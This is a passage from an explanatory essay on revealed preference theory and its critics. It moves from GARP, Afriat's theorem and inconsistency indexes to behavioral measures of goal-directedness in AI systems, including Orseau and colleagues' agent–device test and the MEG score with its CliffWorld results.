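Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose and is upset when the second takes the large one. When the first boy admits that he would have taken the small one himself, the second replies that he has nothing to complain about. Sen thinks this reply works only if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because it pleased him to see his friend with the large one. If he would have taken it out of commitment, he still wanted the large apple and has a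 real complaint. An economist who saw him take the small apple would have wrongly inferred that he was happier with it.

The 1973 paper makes a similar point with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two prisoners each get 2 years if neither confesses and 10 years if both do. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 20 years. Each serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does. If both stay silent because they think it wrong to betray a partner, someone who infers preferences from choices must conclude that each prefers silence to confession. That may be far from how they rank the results for themselves, since each might still prefer going free to serving 2 years. Both also do better by their own ranking than if they had both acted on it, because they serve 2 years each instead of 10.

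In all these cases, a person's choices may be quite regular, but we can't infer the person's welfare from them. Economists can avoid this problem by defining utility as whatever a person's choices maximize, but that definition doesn't show that people pursue their own welfare. Sen, quoted by Jullien, describes such interpretations as attempts "to get an empirical rabbit out of a definitional hat".

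### What makes two choices contradictory

Sen's general argument in the 1993 paper is that two choices can't contradict each other the way the statements "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" do, because a choice isn't a statement. The guest's choices would be contradictory if taking apple A meant "having this apple is better than having nothing" and leaving it meant "having nothing is better than having this apple". But we can read his actions that way only if we already think he is trying to get whichever of the two he finds better, regardless of how it looks. If he is trying to eat well within the limits of politeness, the two actions are consistent.

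By the same reasoning, choices can meet these conditions without being sensible. Suppose the guest takes apple A both times. His choices satisfy contraction consistency and the weak axiom, but if he meant to be polite, he has acted against his own aim. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Sen imagined someone who always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants. Her choices could still be perfectly consistent, because they would follow the reverse of her own ranking.

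Baccelli separates two claims in Sen's argument. The first is that every formal condition of consistency has reasonable exceptions, and the second is that a formal condition is binding only under some assumption about the chooser's preferences. He doubts the first because the exceptions look less clear on closer examination. The woman invited to tea has learned something between her two choices, and the ascetic is really choosing between menus. But Baccelli thinks this strengthens the second claim, because we can't see that the ascetic satisfies contraction consistency without knowing that he cares about being the one who decides.

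This seems right, and it makes Sen's conclusion fairly robust. The polite guest breaks the condition only if apple A is the same option with or without apple B beside it. Deciding whether it is the same requires a view about what matters to him, and the table of his choices doesn't contain that information.

### Redescribing the options

The most common reply to Sen's examples is that they describe the options badly. If "the last apple" and "an apple with another beside it" are different options, the guest has the ranking

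1. an apple with another beside it
2. nothing
3. the last apple

and both his choices fit it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this into a general method. They take every pair consisting of an option and a menu, such as apple A from the bowl with one apple, and ask which pairs the chooser has no relevant reason to distinguish. Pairs that are alike in this sense count as a single option. They then apply the old conditions to the new options.

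How much testable content remains depends on how finely the method divides the options, which we can show by counting the guest's possible choices. Suppose he picks exactly one item from each of four menus: apple A or nothing, apple B or nothing, apple A or apple B, and all three options. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to do this. The table shows how many of these contraction consistency allows under each description.

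| How we describe an apple | Patterns allowed | Patterns ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| by which apple it is | 6 | 18 |
| by which apple it is and whether it is the last one | 16 | 8 |
| by which apple it is and the whole menu | 24 | 0 |

If the options are described simply as apple A, apple B and nothing, six patterns of choice pass, one for each strict ranking of the three. If taking the last apple counts as a separate option, the polite guest's pattern also passes, as do a number of less polite ones. Some patterns still fail, such as taking apple A when all three options are open but apple B when the guest has to take one of the apples. If the description of each option includes the whole menu, every pattern passes, as Broome and Dreier noticed about Maurice.

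Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that redescription can only make the conditions easier to satisfy, so choices that met a condition before still meet it afterwards. They accept that the method does not weaken Sen's argument, because someone must still say which pairs are alike, and they take that information as given. Sen called defining options by what they mean to the chooser "quite hopeless in invoking inter-menu consistency", especially when that meaning changes with the menu. This seems a little too strong, because in the guest example the middle description still rules out a third of the patterns.

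*Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* (Hédoin, 2016) reports that some defenders of revealed preference, the neo-Samuelsonians, consider Sen's arguments harmless because the theory doesn't deny that motives and other mental processes exist. They therefore see little point in insisting that preferences are separate from choices or in bringing in external factors. An economist of this school can accept that the guest has manners, include "last apple" in the description of the option, and still use the theory.

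That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theory treats people as having no minds, but a weaker answer to Sen's 1993 argument, because the economist still has to decide which differences matter. If she decides after seeing the choices, she can make any record look consistent. Deciding beforehand gives her a real test, since she can turn out to be wrong, but it requires some idea of what guests care about.

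She might get that idea from other choices. After watching the guest leave the last apple at several parties, she could predict that he will also leave the last pear, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. This is probably the best defense of the neo-Samuelsonian position, since the guest does not have to explain his choices. But another guest might leave the last apple because he suspects that everyone else has looked at it and found something wrong with it. To tell the two guests apart, the economist would have to think of this suspicion herself and then offer a last apple that is clearly good.

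The economists Bossert and Suzumura keep the original options and redescribe the menus instead. In their approach, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain it, a social norm rules out certain options on each menu, and the consistency conditions apply to the rest. When the bowl holds one apple, a polite guest can choose only "nothing", so leaving the apple doesn't conflict with his other choices. This approach still provides a clear test, because the guest must make the same choice from any two menus that are identical once the forbidden options are removed. But it assumes that he never breaks the norm, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues find implausible. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't had one for five years may well take the last mango, although he would leave the last pear. He is weighing politeness against other things, and a theory that treats rude options as unavailable can't represent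 this.

### Making the process part of what people want

Another reply is to accept that people care about processes and include them among the objects of preference. Sen himself had pointed in this direction in a 1997 paper on preferences over comprehensive outcomes. Martin Sandbu builds on that paper in *Valuing Processes* (2007), which drops the usual assumption that people care only about final results. He extends the formal theory of preference to cover processes and finds that choices still satisfy the weak axiom if certain separability conditions hold.

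Preferences are separable, roughly speaking, when a person's ranking of one feature doesn't depend on the others. In the simplest case we can write the value of a comprehensive outcome as a sum,

$$U(e, p) = u(e) + v(p)$$

where *e* is the end state and *p* the process that leads to it. If all the options on a menu involve the same process, $v(p)$ adds the same amount to each of them and can't affect which one is best. The person therefore ranks end states in the same way whatever the process, and her choices satisfy the weak axiom even if we record only the end states.

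But then we can't tell from those choices how much she cares about the process. A woman who hates having a host tell her where to sit would pick the same chairs as a woman who doesn't mind. To tell them apart, we would have to let them choose between processes, perhaps by asking what they would pay to pick their own seat.

The guest at the garden party ranks the comfortable chair above a hard one when the host chooses her seat and below it when she chooses for herself, so her preferences aren't separable. She violates the weak axiom if we record only who sits where, but she may satisfy it if we record comprehensive outcomes. Her ranking would then put "comfortable chair, given by the host" at the top and "comfortable chair, taken by me" near the bottom.

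This avoids the arbitrariness of adding the whole menu to every option, because we have said which parts of the process count. But it still limits what we can learn from choices. As with Maurice, parts of her ranking will never show up in her behavior. We can't offer her a direct choice between receiving the chair unasked and taking it herself, because choosing to receive it would amount to asking for it.

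In an essay from the 1990s, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen grants that economists still have practical reasons to use the conditions, but he thinks any attempt to defend or even interpret them without an external reference will fail. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that economists use the conditions both as a standard of rationality and as a hypothesis about how people behave. The polite guest is a counterexample to the standard, because he fails it without being irrational. As a hypothesis, contraction consistency is false of him at dinner parties but may be true of him at a market stall, where he can buy the last apple without offending anybody.

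## The economists' view that consistent choice is a testable claim

The options are much easier to specify at a market stall than at a dinner party. Someone with $10 to spend can buy any combination of goods, which economists call a bundle, that costs $10 or less at the posted prices. Before looking at the data, economists decide to describe each bundle only by the quantity of each good in it. They also assume that people prefer more of a good to less. Under these restrictions, as few as two purchases can refute the claim that someone maximizes a utility function.

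### Two purchases that no utility function fits

Suppose a man buys only bread and cheese. He makes two trips to the shop and spends $10 each time.

| | Price of bread | Price of cheese | What he buys | Cost of the other trip's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | $1 | $2 | 2 bread, 4 cheese | $8 |
| Second trip | $2 | $1 | 4 bread, 2 cheese | $8 |

On the first trip, he could have bought 4 bread and 3 cheese for his $10, which is the second trip's bundle plus an extra cheese. He took 2 bread and 4 cheese instead. If he maximizes a utility function, that function must rank the first trip's bundle above the second's. But on the second trip he could have bought 3 bread and 4 cheese, which is the first trip's bundle plus an extra loaf, and he took 4 bread and 2 cheese. So the function must also rank the second bundle above the first, which is impossible.

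To state the general rule, let $p_t$ be the prices at purchase $t$, $x_t$ the bundle the buyer chose, and $p_t \cdot x_s$ the cost of bundle $x_s$ at those prices. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give the standard definitions:

- **Direct revealed preference:** $x_t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x_s$ if the buyer chose $x_t$ when $x_s$ cost no more, so that $p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$. The preference is strict if $x_s$ cost less.
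- **Indirect revealed preference:** $x_t$ is indirectly revealed preferred to $x_s$ if a chain of direct revealed preferences leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$.
- **The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP):** if $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$, directly or indirectly, then $x_s$ is not strictly directly revealed preferred to $x_t$.

The man with the bread and cheese violates GARP in the simplest way, with two purchases that contradict each other. A longer chain of purchases can also violate it. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example in which a consumer spends 11 on the first of three bundles when the third would have cost 15. That purchase doesn't directly show which of the two the consumer prefers. But the consumer also chose the first bundle when the second was cheaper, and the second when the third was cheaper, so the first is indirectly revealed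 preferred to the third. On another occasion the consumer chose the third when the first was cheaper, which violates GARP.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is exactly the right condition. Afriat's theorem states that, for any finite set of purchases, the following are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$,

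$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

3. There is a continuous, concave utility function, increasing in the quantities of goods, for which every $x_t$ was the best bundle the buyer could afford at the time, or tied for best.

We can think of $u_t$ as the utility of the bundle bought in purchase $t$ and $\lambda_t$ as roughly the utility of one more dollar at that purchase. For the bread and cheese, the inequalities require $u_2 \le u_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is false because both lambdas are positive.

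The theorem replaces a search through infinitely many functions with a finite check. If the purchases fail the check, no suitable function fits them. If they pass, no further test of the same data could show that the buyer isn't maximizing utility, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. Requiring the function to be concave, which means roughly that extra units add less and less, doesn't make the test stricter. If any function that always favors some nearby bundle over the present one fits the purchases, a concave one does too.

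Shah's proof that any behavior maximizes some utility function still holds. A function that gives 1 to the two bundles the man bought and 0 to all others fits both of his trips. The economists exclude it because it ranks 4 bread and 3 cheese below 4 bread and 2 cheese. They also exclude functions that treat bread on Monday and bread on Tuesday as different goods, and they assume the buyer's tastes stay the same between trips. Echenique (2021) notes in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* that sufficiently unstable preferences can account for any data.

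So the purchases refute the combined claim that one unchanging utility function ranks the bundles, that only quantities matter, and that more is better. The man may have been buying cheese for a guest on the first trip, or someone else in his household may have made the second. Sen would rightly say that the combined claim brings in assumptions from outside the choices. But it can still be tested against what shoppers buy, and it is false for some of them. In the supermarket records Kader analyzes, 396 households violate GARP.

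### Measuring the size of a violation

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so a buyer with one small inconsistency fails along with a buyer whose purchases make no sense. In 1973, Afriat proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which, according to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), measures how far a data set is from fitting a utility function exactly.

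The idea is to ignore comparisons in which the rejected bundle was only slightly cheaper. We pick a number *e* between 0 and 1 and count a rejected bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than *e* times what the buyer spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. For the man with the bread and cheese, each rejected bundle cost $8 out of a budget of $10. If *e* is 0.9, the limit is $9, so both comparisons count and still contradict each other. If *e* is 0.8, the limit is exactly $8, so neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears, which makes his index 0.8.

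The money pump index, which Echenique and two colleagues proposed in 2011, asks how much a trader could extract from the contradiction. On the first trip, the man paid $2 more for his bundle than the other one would have cost, so the upgrade was apparently worth at least $2 to him. On the second trip, he paid $2 more for the opposite upgrade. A trader who sold him both upgrades would collect $4, out of the $20 he spent in total:

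$$\text{MPI} = \frac{(10 - 8) + (10 - 8)}{10 + 10} = \frac{4}{20} = 0.2$$

Whether openness to this kind of exploitation is evidence about an agent's goals is a separate question. The index also has a practical drawback as a measure of inconsistency, because a set of purchases usually contains many cycles. Kader's three-bundle consumer has three cycles, with values of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2, which average about 0.19. With 25 purchases, there are over a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone, so Kader estimates the average from a sample.

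Echenique objects to reading an efficiency index of 0.8 as "this buyer wasted 20% of his money", as many empirical papers do. He argues that waste means reaching the same level of well-being at a higher cost than necessary, and no utility function fits these choices, so the level is undefined. In his counterexample, a consumer spends a dollar on each of two occasions, when the rejected bundle would have cost 50 cents on one and 80 cents on the other. The efficiency index is 0.8, but buying each bundle at the other occasion's prices would have cost $1.30 instead of $2, a saving of 35%. The two indexes give the same figure for the bread and cheese only because that example is symmetrical.

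An index of 0.8 guarantees only that, for some utility function, the buyer could never have done better while also spending 20% less. The index doesn't measure how steady a buyer's tastes are. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice acts on the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period, and both score 0.8.

The efficiency index can also miss a violation entirely. Suppose the rejected bundle would have cost exactly $10 on the first trip and $8 on the second. This violates GARP, but any *e* below 1 removes the first comparison, so the index is 1. The money pump index is 0.1 here, and it is positive whenever GARP fails. But Andrews notes that this index can jump when the choices change only slightly. Andrews proposes using such measures to evaluate and train AI systems, and wants a penalty that changes smoothly.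 The proposed penalty is 1 minus the efficiency index, with prices drawn at random so that exact ties almost never occur.

### Tests that are hard to fail

Passing a revealed preference test means little if almost any behavior would pass. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the usual way of checking this to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing at random from the bundles that use up their budgets. In 1987 Stephen Bronars worked out how often such consumers would fail revealed preference tests. The more often they fail a test, the greater its power.

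The bread-and-cheese test has very little power to detect random choice. If someone spends *s* dollars on cheese on the first trip, that bundle would cost 20 − 1.5*s* dollars at the second trip's prices, which is below $10 only if *s* is more than two thirds of the budget. By symmetry, a shopper fails the test only by spending more than two thirds of the money on the more expensive good on both trips. A shopper who divides the money at random does this with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so eight out of nine random shoppers pass.

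Suppose an observer initially gives equal chances to two hypotheses, that a shopper maximizes a utility function and that the shopper spends at random. After a pass, the chance of maximizing rises only from 50% to about 53%. More purchases help. If the shopper faces each set of prices five times, a random shopper passes only when at least one set of prices never prompts the extreme spending, which has a probability of

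$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5\right)^2 \approx 0.25$$

A pass would then raise the chance from 50% to about 80%.

More goods have the opposite effect, making GARP easier to satisfy. Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible behavior that satisfies GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, as long as relative prices stay within bounds and continue to vary. To violate GARP, a buyer must concentrate spending on particular goods at particular prices, as the man did with cheese. With many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread spending across many of them, which rarely produces a violation.

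Their simulations, which use price variation similar to that in supermarket data, suggest that the problem starts early:

| Number of purchases | Number of goods at which 95% of random behavior passes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 50 | 20 |

Choosing the budgets carefully makes the test somewhat better at detecting random behavior. With 25 purchases of 20 goods, about 99% of random behavior passes at the simulated prices, but only 60% passes under a well-known experimental design. Another design, which adjusts each new budget so that the previous bundle is just affordable, does worse than random prices. It can push the budgets so far apart that they seldom cross, and choices can contradict each other only when budgets cross.

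Stronger assumptions about the buyer make the test much more demanding. Suppose a buyer's ranking of bundles within one group of goods, such as foods, doesn't depend on how much the buyer has of everything else. With 24 goods and 10 purchases, 99.96% of random behavior passes GARP. If the test also assumes that the 24 goods fall into six such groups of four, at most 7% passes. But this is an assumption about what the buyer cares about, and a failure may only mean that the assumption was wrong.

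AI systems are convenient subjects in this respect. Andrews points out that researchers can cheaply generate many choice problems and collect a model's answers, so they can use few goods and many budgets. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) already applies GARP to language models.

### Spending half on each good

A system without goals need not spend at random. A short program could spend half its budget on bread and half on cheese, whatever the prices. On the man's first trip it would buy 5 bread and 2.5 cheese, and on his second, 2.5 bread and 5 cheese. Each bundle would have cost $12.50 on the other trip, more than the program's budget, so neither is revealed preferred to the other.

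The program passes GARP at any prices, with any number of purchases. Let $b$ and $c$ be the quantities of bread and cheese, and take the utility function

$$U(b, c) = b \times c$$

This is a simple case of a Cobb-Douglas function. At fixed prices, the product of the quantities is proportional to the product of the amounts spent on them. Two amounts with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so someone maximizing $U$ would spend half on each good. A program that always spent 80% on bread and 20% on cheese would also pass, because its choices maximize a different Cobb-Douglas function.

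The program performs two divisions for each good and never compares two bundles. Its author may have chosen equal shares arbitrarily. No record of purchases, however long, could distinguish the program from a shopper who really values bread and cheese in this way, because the two would buy the same things at all prices and budgets.

An offer to trade might distinguish the shopper from the program. After the first trip, we could offer 4 bread and 4 cheese in exchange for the 5 bread and 2.5 cheese. The shopper would accept because the trade raises the product of the two quantities from 12.5 to 16. The program has no instructions for trades, so it would do nothing. GARP can't reveal this difference because it tests only purchases, and the program's purchases satisfy it.

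Other simple rules pass consistency tests. A satisficer goes through a list of options and takes the first one that is good enough. Rubinstein and Salant show that if we ignore the order of the list and record every option the satisficer would take under some order, the result satisfies the weak axiom. The recorded choices look like they come from a ranking with only two levels, good enough and not good enough. Such a rule serves some purpose, but the person following it isn't looking for the best option.

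Even when a system has an objective, passing the test does not identify it. Many utility functions fit the same finite set of purchases, and Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model could have a terrible utility function.

### Behaviorism and mentalism

Whether the budget-splitting program has preferences depends on whether a preference is only a way of describing choices or something real that explains them. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the first view behaviorism and the second mentalism. For a mentalist, preferences explain choices much as electrons explain the tracks in a cloud chamber.

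Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a radical behaviorism in *The case for mindless economics* (2008). Dietrich and List find three claims in it: only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximization of some function. Gul and Pesendorfer argue, in a passage the economics blog Noahpinion (2015) quotes, that no physiological examination can determine how averse to risk someone is. If a theory inspired by brain scans predicts new choices, economists can test it by observing choices.

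For many purposes this is reasonable. A baker who wants to know how much bread people will buy at a higher price doesn't need to know whether they love bread or just divide their money by habit. A review at Econlib (2006), otherwise rather critical, accepts the related point that findings in one field can't contradict a field with a different subject, just as a study of cats can't refute a theorem about prime numbers.

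Dietrich and List reply that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists have only pots, pans and other remains as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise accept only choices as evidence and still hold that the choices are evidence of something else. Dietrich and List also argue that scientists normally believe in whatever their best theories refer to unless they have reason to doubt those theories, and that our best theories of economic decisions refer to preferences and beliefs.

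The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a more specific mentalism in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He defines a preference as a person's ranking of alternatives in light of everything that person considers relevant, and argues that preferences lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. Suppose a woman takes the bus because she wrongly thinks the trains are on strike. An observer who knows that the trains are running will infer that she prefers the bus, when she would rather have taken the train.

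Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this criticism. Economists have to consider mental states, including beliefs, when deciding which options to model an agent as choosing between. The woman didn't know the train was an option, so we can't infer from her choice whether she would have preferred it. But Thoma argues that this "limited mentalism" concerns only the options, and that economists can still interpret preferences between them in terms of choice. This seems to save the theory from incoherence, but the theory still isn't purely behavioral, because economists have to find out what the woman believed and can't learn that from her trip.

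In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma also questions whether the preferences in decision theory are everyday preferences. Someone who prefers coffee to tea may still choose tea before an important meeting because it is better for her nerves. Decision theory handles this by describing the options more finely, for example as "tea before an important meeting", and Thoma doubts that people have mental preferences between options described that way. Hausman answers that people's choices are no more finely described than their wants, so interpreting preferences as choices idealizes too. The dispute continues. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds it surprising that the theory has survived so much criticism but acknowledges that it remains powerful among economists.

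A claim about an AI system's goals needs the mentalist reading, at least in a modest form. People who worry about such goals want to know what the system will do when it has more money, more freedom or less supervision than in any test. A utility function that merely redescribes the tested choices implies nothing about those situations. Hausman similarly argues that how someone voted in the last election helps us predict their vote between two new candidates only because it is evidence of which policies and personalities they like.

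A behaviorist could respond that a preference covers all the choices a system would make, including ones nobody has offered it. If two systems would make the same choice in every possible situation, the difference between them is no threat to anyone. I think this is correct, but an investigator never observes all of these choices. To predict the ones she hasn't observed, she needs a hypothesis about what produces the system's choices, such as "it wants as much money as possible" or "it divides its budget in two."

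The modest form of mentalism doesn't require consciousness, because Dietrich and List count a state as a preference largely for its role in motivating action. Guala calls preferences neither mental nor behavioral, and treats them as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many physical causes, which would allow a robot or a committee to have them. Either account can apply to a machine, but Dietrich and List's argument for believing in preferences applies only where our best theory of a system refers to them. It doesn't cover the budget-splitting program, because the best theory of that program is its few lines of code, which contain prices and a division by two but no ranking of bundles.

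## The view that a goal is whatever best predicts behavior

Unlike the budget-splitting program, a chess program may well be best explained as trying to win. On one influential view, having a goal just means being best explained as trying to achieve something. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) argued that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent. AI researchers have since turned this idea into scores calculated from a system's behavior.

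### The intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of nature. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its maker intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail in conditions the clock wasn't designed for, such as being filled with liquid helium.

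When we take the intentional stance toward a thing, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. For example, we can predict that a chess computer won't take your knight by assuming that it knows this would eventually lose it a rook and that it wants to keep the rook. Making the same prediction from the computer's circuits would take far longer.

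For Dennett, a system on which this strategy reliably works is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. He still regards belief as objective, because the strategy can fail. Astrologers also have a strategy for predicting people's behavior. If it worked on some people, we could call them "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows, it works on no one.

This gives us a reply to Shah's proof. As Fernandez observed, the function that fits the twitching robot predicts nothing, so it gives us no reason to credit the robot with a goal. But the intentional stance also works on some very simple things. Dennett applies it to a thermostat, which he describes as turning off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough. He even includes lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground. Whether the stance is useful here depends on what we compare it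 with.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare goal-based explanations with mechanical ones. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if we describe it by a goal it is trying to achieve. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so physics explains its motion better. For the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves, a mechanical description is mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple. The budget-splitting program seems to be another, since "spend half on each good" is about as short as "maximize the product of the quantities".

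Their method starts with even odds between the two explanations and updates them by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability that an agent would have acted as the system did, averaged over a list of possible goals, and $M_d$ is the probability that a device would have done so, averaged over a list of possible rules. Each agent takes a best action for its goal most of the time and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$, and the method averages over different values of $\varepsilon$.

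Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons. The possible goals were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. For the possible devices, each move depended only on what was in front of them and which way they had last moved.

| What the triangle did | Favored explanation | Odds in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 100 million to 1 |
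| went straight to the magenta balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 were enough | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The odds for the random mover are misleading because both explanations predicted its moves slightly worse than a guess that gave each of the four directions an equal chance. The method can only show which of its two explanations did better, even when both are poor.

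The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned to the green one. If an agent has to keep the same goal throughout, the device explanation fits this path better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent explanation fit much better. Similarly, a triangle that ran in circles because it was guarding something would count as a device, because guarding isn't among the four goals.

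They also describe a more general version that includes every rule a computer could follow and gives more weight to rules with shorter descriptions. This weakens the distinction between agents and devices, because a rule may include a program that works out the best move for a given goal. Anything we can describe as an agent, we can therefore also describe as a device by adding that program, which lengthens the description by a fixed amount. This limits how strongly any behavior can favor the agent explanation. As a remedy, they consider penalizing rules that take a long time to compute.

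### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It treats a system as goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict the system's actions better than chance by supposing that it is optimizing that function.

To calculate it, we need to know how something with a given goal would act, including something that pursues the goal badly. For each average utility that is possible in the environment, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the policy with the most entropy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. When there is a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

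$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a', s]}}$$

This is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, better actions become more likely, and in the limit of infinite $\beta$ the policy takes only the best ones. A negative $\beta$ makes worse actions more likely. Policies of this kind are called soft-optimal.

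The score of a policy $\pi$ is how much better the best-fitting soft-optimal policy predicts its actions than chance does:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

where $n_t$ is the number of actions available at step $t$ and the logarithms are natural.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or the right with equal chances. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it goes toward it with probability 0.8. Let the utility be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A soft-optimal mouse goes toward the cheese with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$, which is 0.8 when $\beta = \log 2$. The average log probability that this policy gives to the real mouse's moves is

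$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

For a coin flip, it is $\log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable at infinite $\beta$, so its MEG is $0 - (-0.69) = 0.69$.

Most tasks involve many decisions, and the value of an action then depends on what the system will do later. MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for Markov decision processes, which are step-by-step problems where the next state depends only on the present state and action:

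1. Choose a starting value of $\beta$.
2. Work backwards from the last step to find the value of each action, assuming that the system will also be soft-optimal afterwards:

$$Q_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, Q_{t+1}(s', a')}\right]$$

3. Build the soft-optimal policy, in which the probability of each action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$.
4. Compare its average utility with that of the real policy. If the real policy does better, raise $\beta$, and if it does worse, lower $\beta$.
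5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the two averages match, and then calculate how much better than chance the soft-optimal policy predicts the real one.

The mouse example has only one step, and the mouse's average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At $\beta = 0$ the soft-optimal mouse averages 0, so $\beta$ has to rise until the two averages match, at $\beta = \log 2$. The procedure can't get stuck at the wrong value, because accuracy as a function of $\beta$ has a single peak.

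If nobody knows what the system might want, the algorithm can also adjust the utility function, for example by representing it as a neural network and training it to improve the predictions. The search may miss the best function, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG meets three requirements:

- The score stays the same if we add a constant to the utility function or multiply it by any number except zero. A simpler method that always used $\beta = 1$ would rate the perfect mouse as more goal-directed toward twice the utility function than toward the function itself, although both describe the same preferences.
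- The score is 0 for a policy that acts completely at random. It can't exceed the sum of $\log n_t$ over all decisions, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal one.
- A system always scores 0 for a utility function that it can't affect.

Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The score measures how unlikely the mouse is to have got its record with the cheese by accident, whether that record is good or bad. If this seems wrong, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

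They also prove a result about goals that serve other goals. If a system can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. An investigator therefore doesn't have to wait a week for evidence, but a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't show that the system wants that state for its own sake.

### The cliff experiments

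MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping onto the cliff between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing it one square further up, toward the cliff. The goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10, and any other square −1.

In one experiment, "Measuring Goal-Directedness" widens the goal from one square to four and each time scores a policy that is optimal for that goal. It calculates the policy's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for the real goal, then searches for the utility function over squares that gives the highest MEG.

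| Squares in the goal | MEG for the real goal | Highest MEG found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The real goal scores much lower when it is wide, because more policies do well at an easy goal, so doing well is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. The search results don't show this drop because, even with four goal squares, the optimal policy heads for the nearest ones, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the real goal does. These results are only lower bounds, since the search can miss higher-scoring functions. With one goal square, for example, it missed the real utility function, which scores 37.8.

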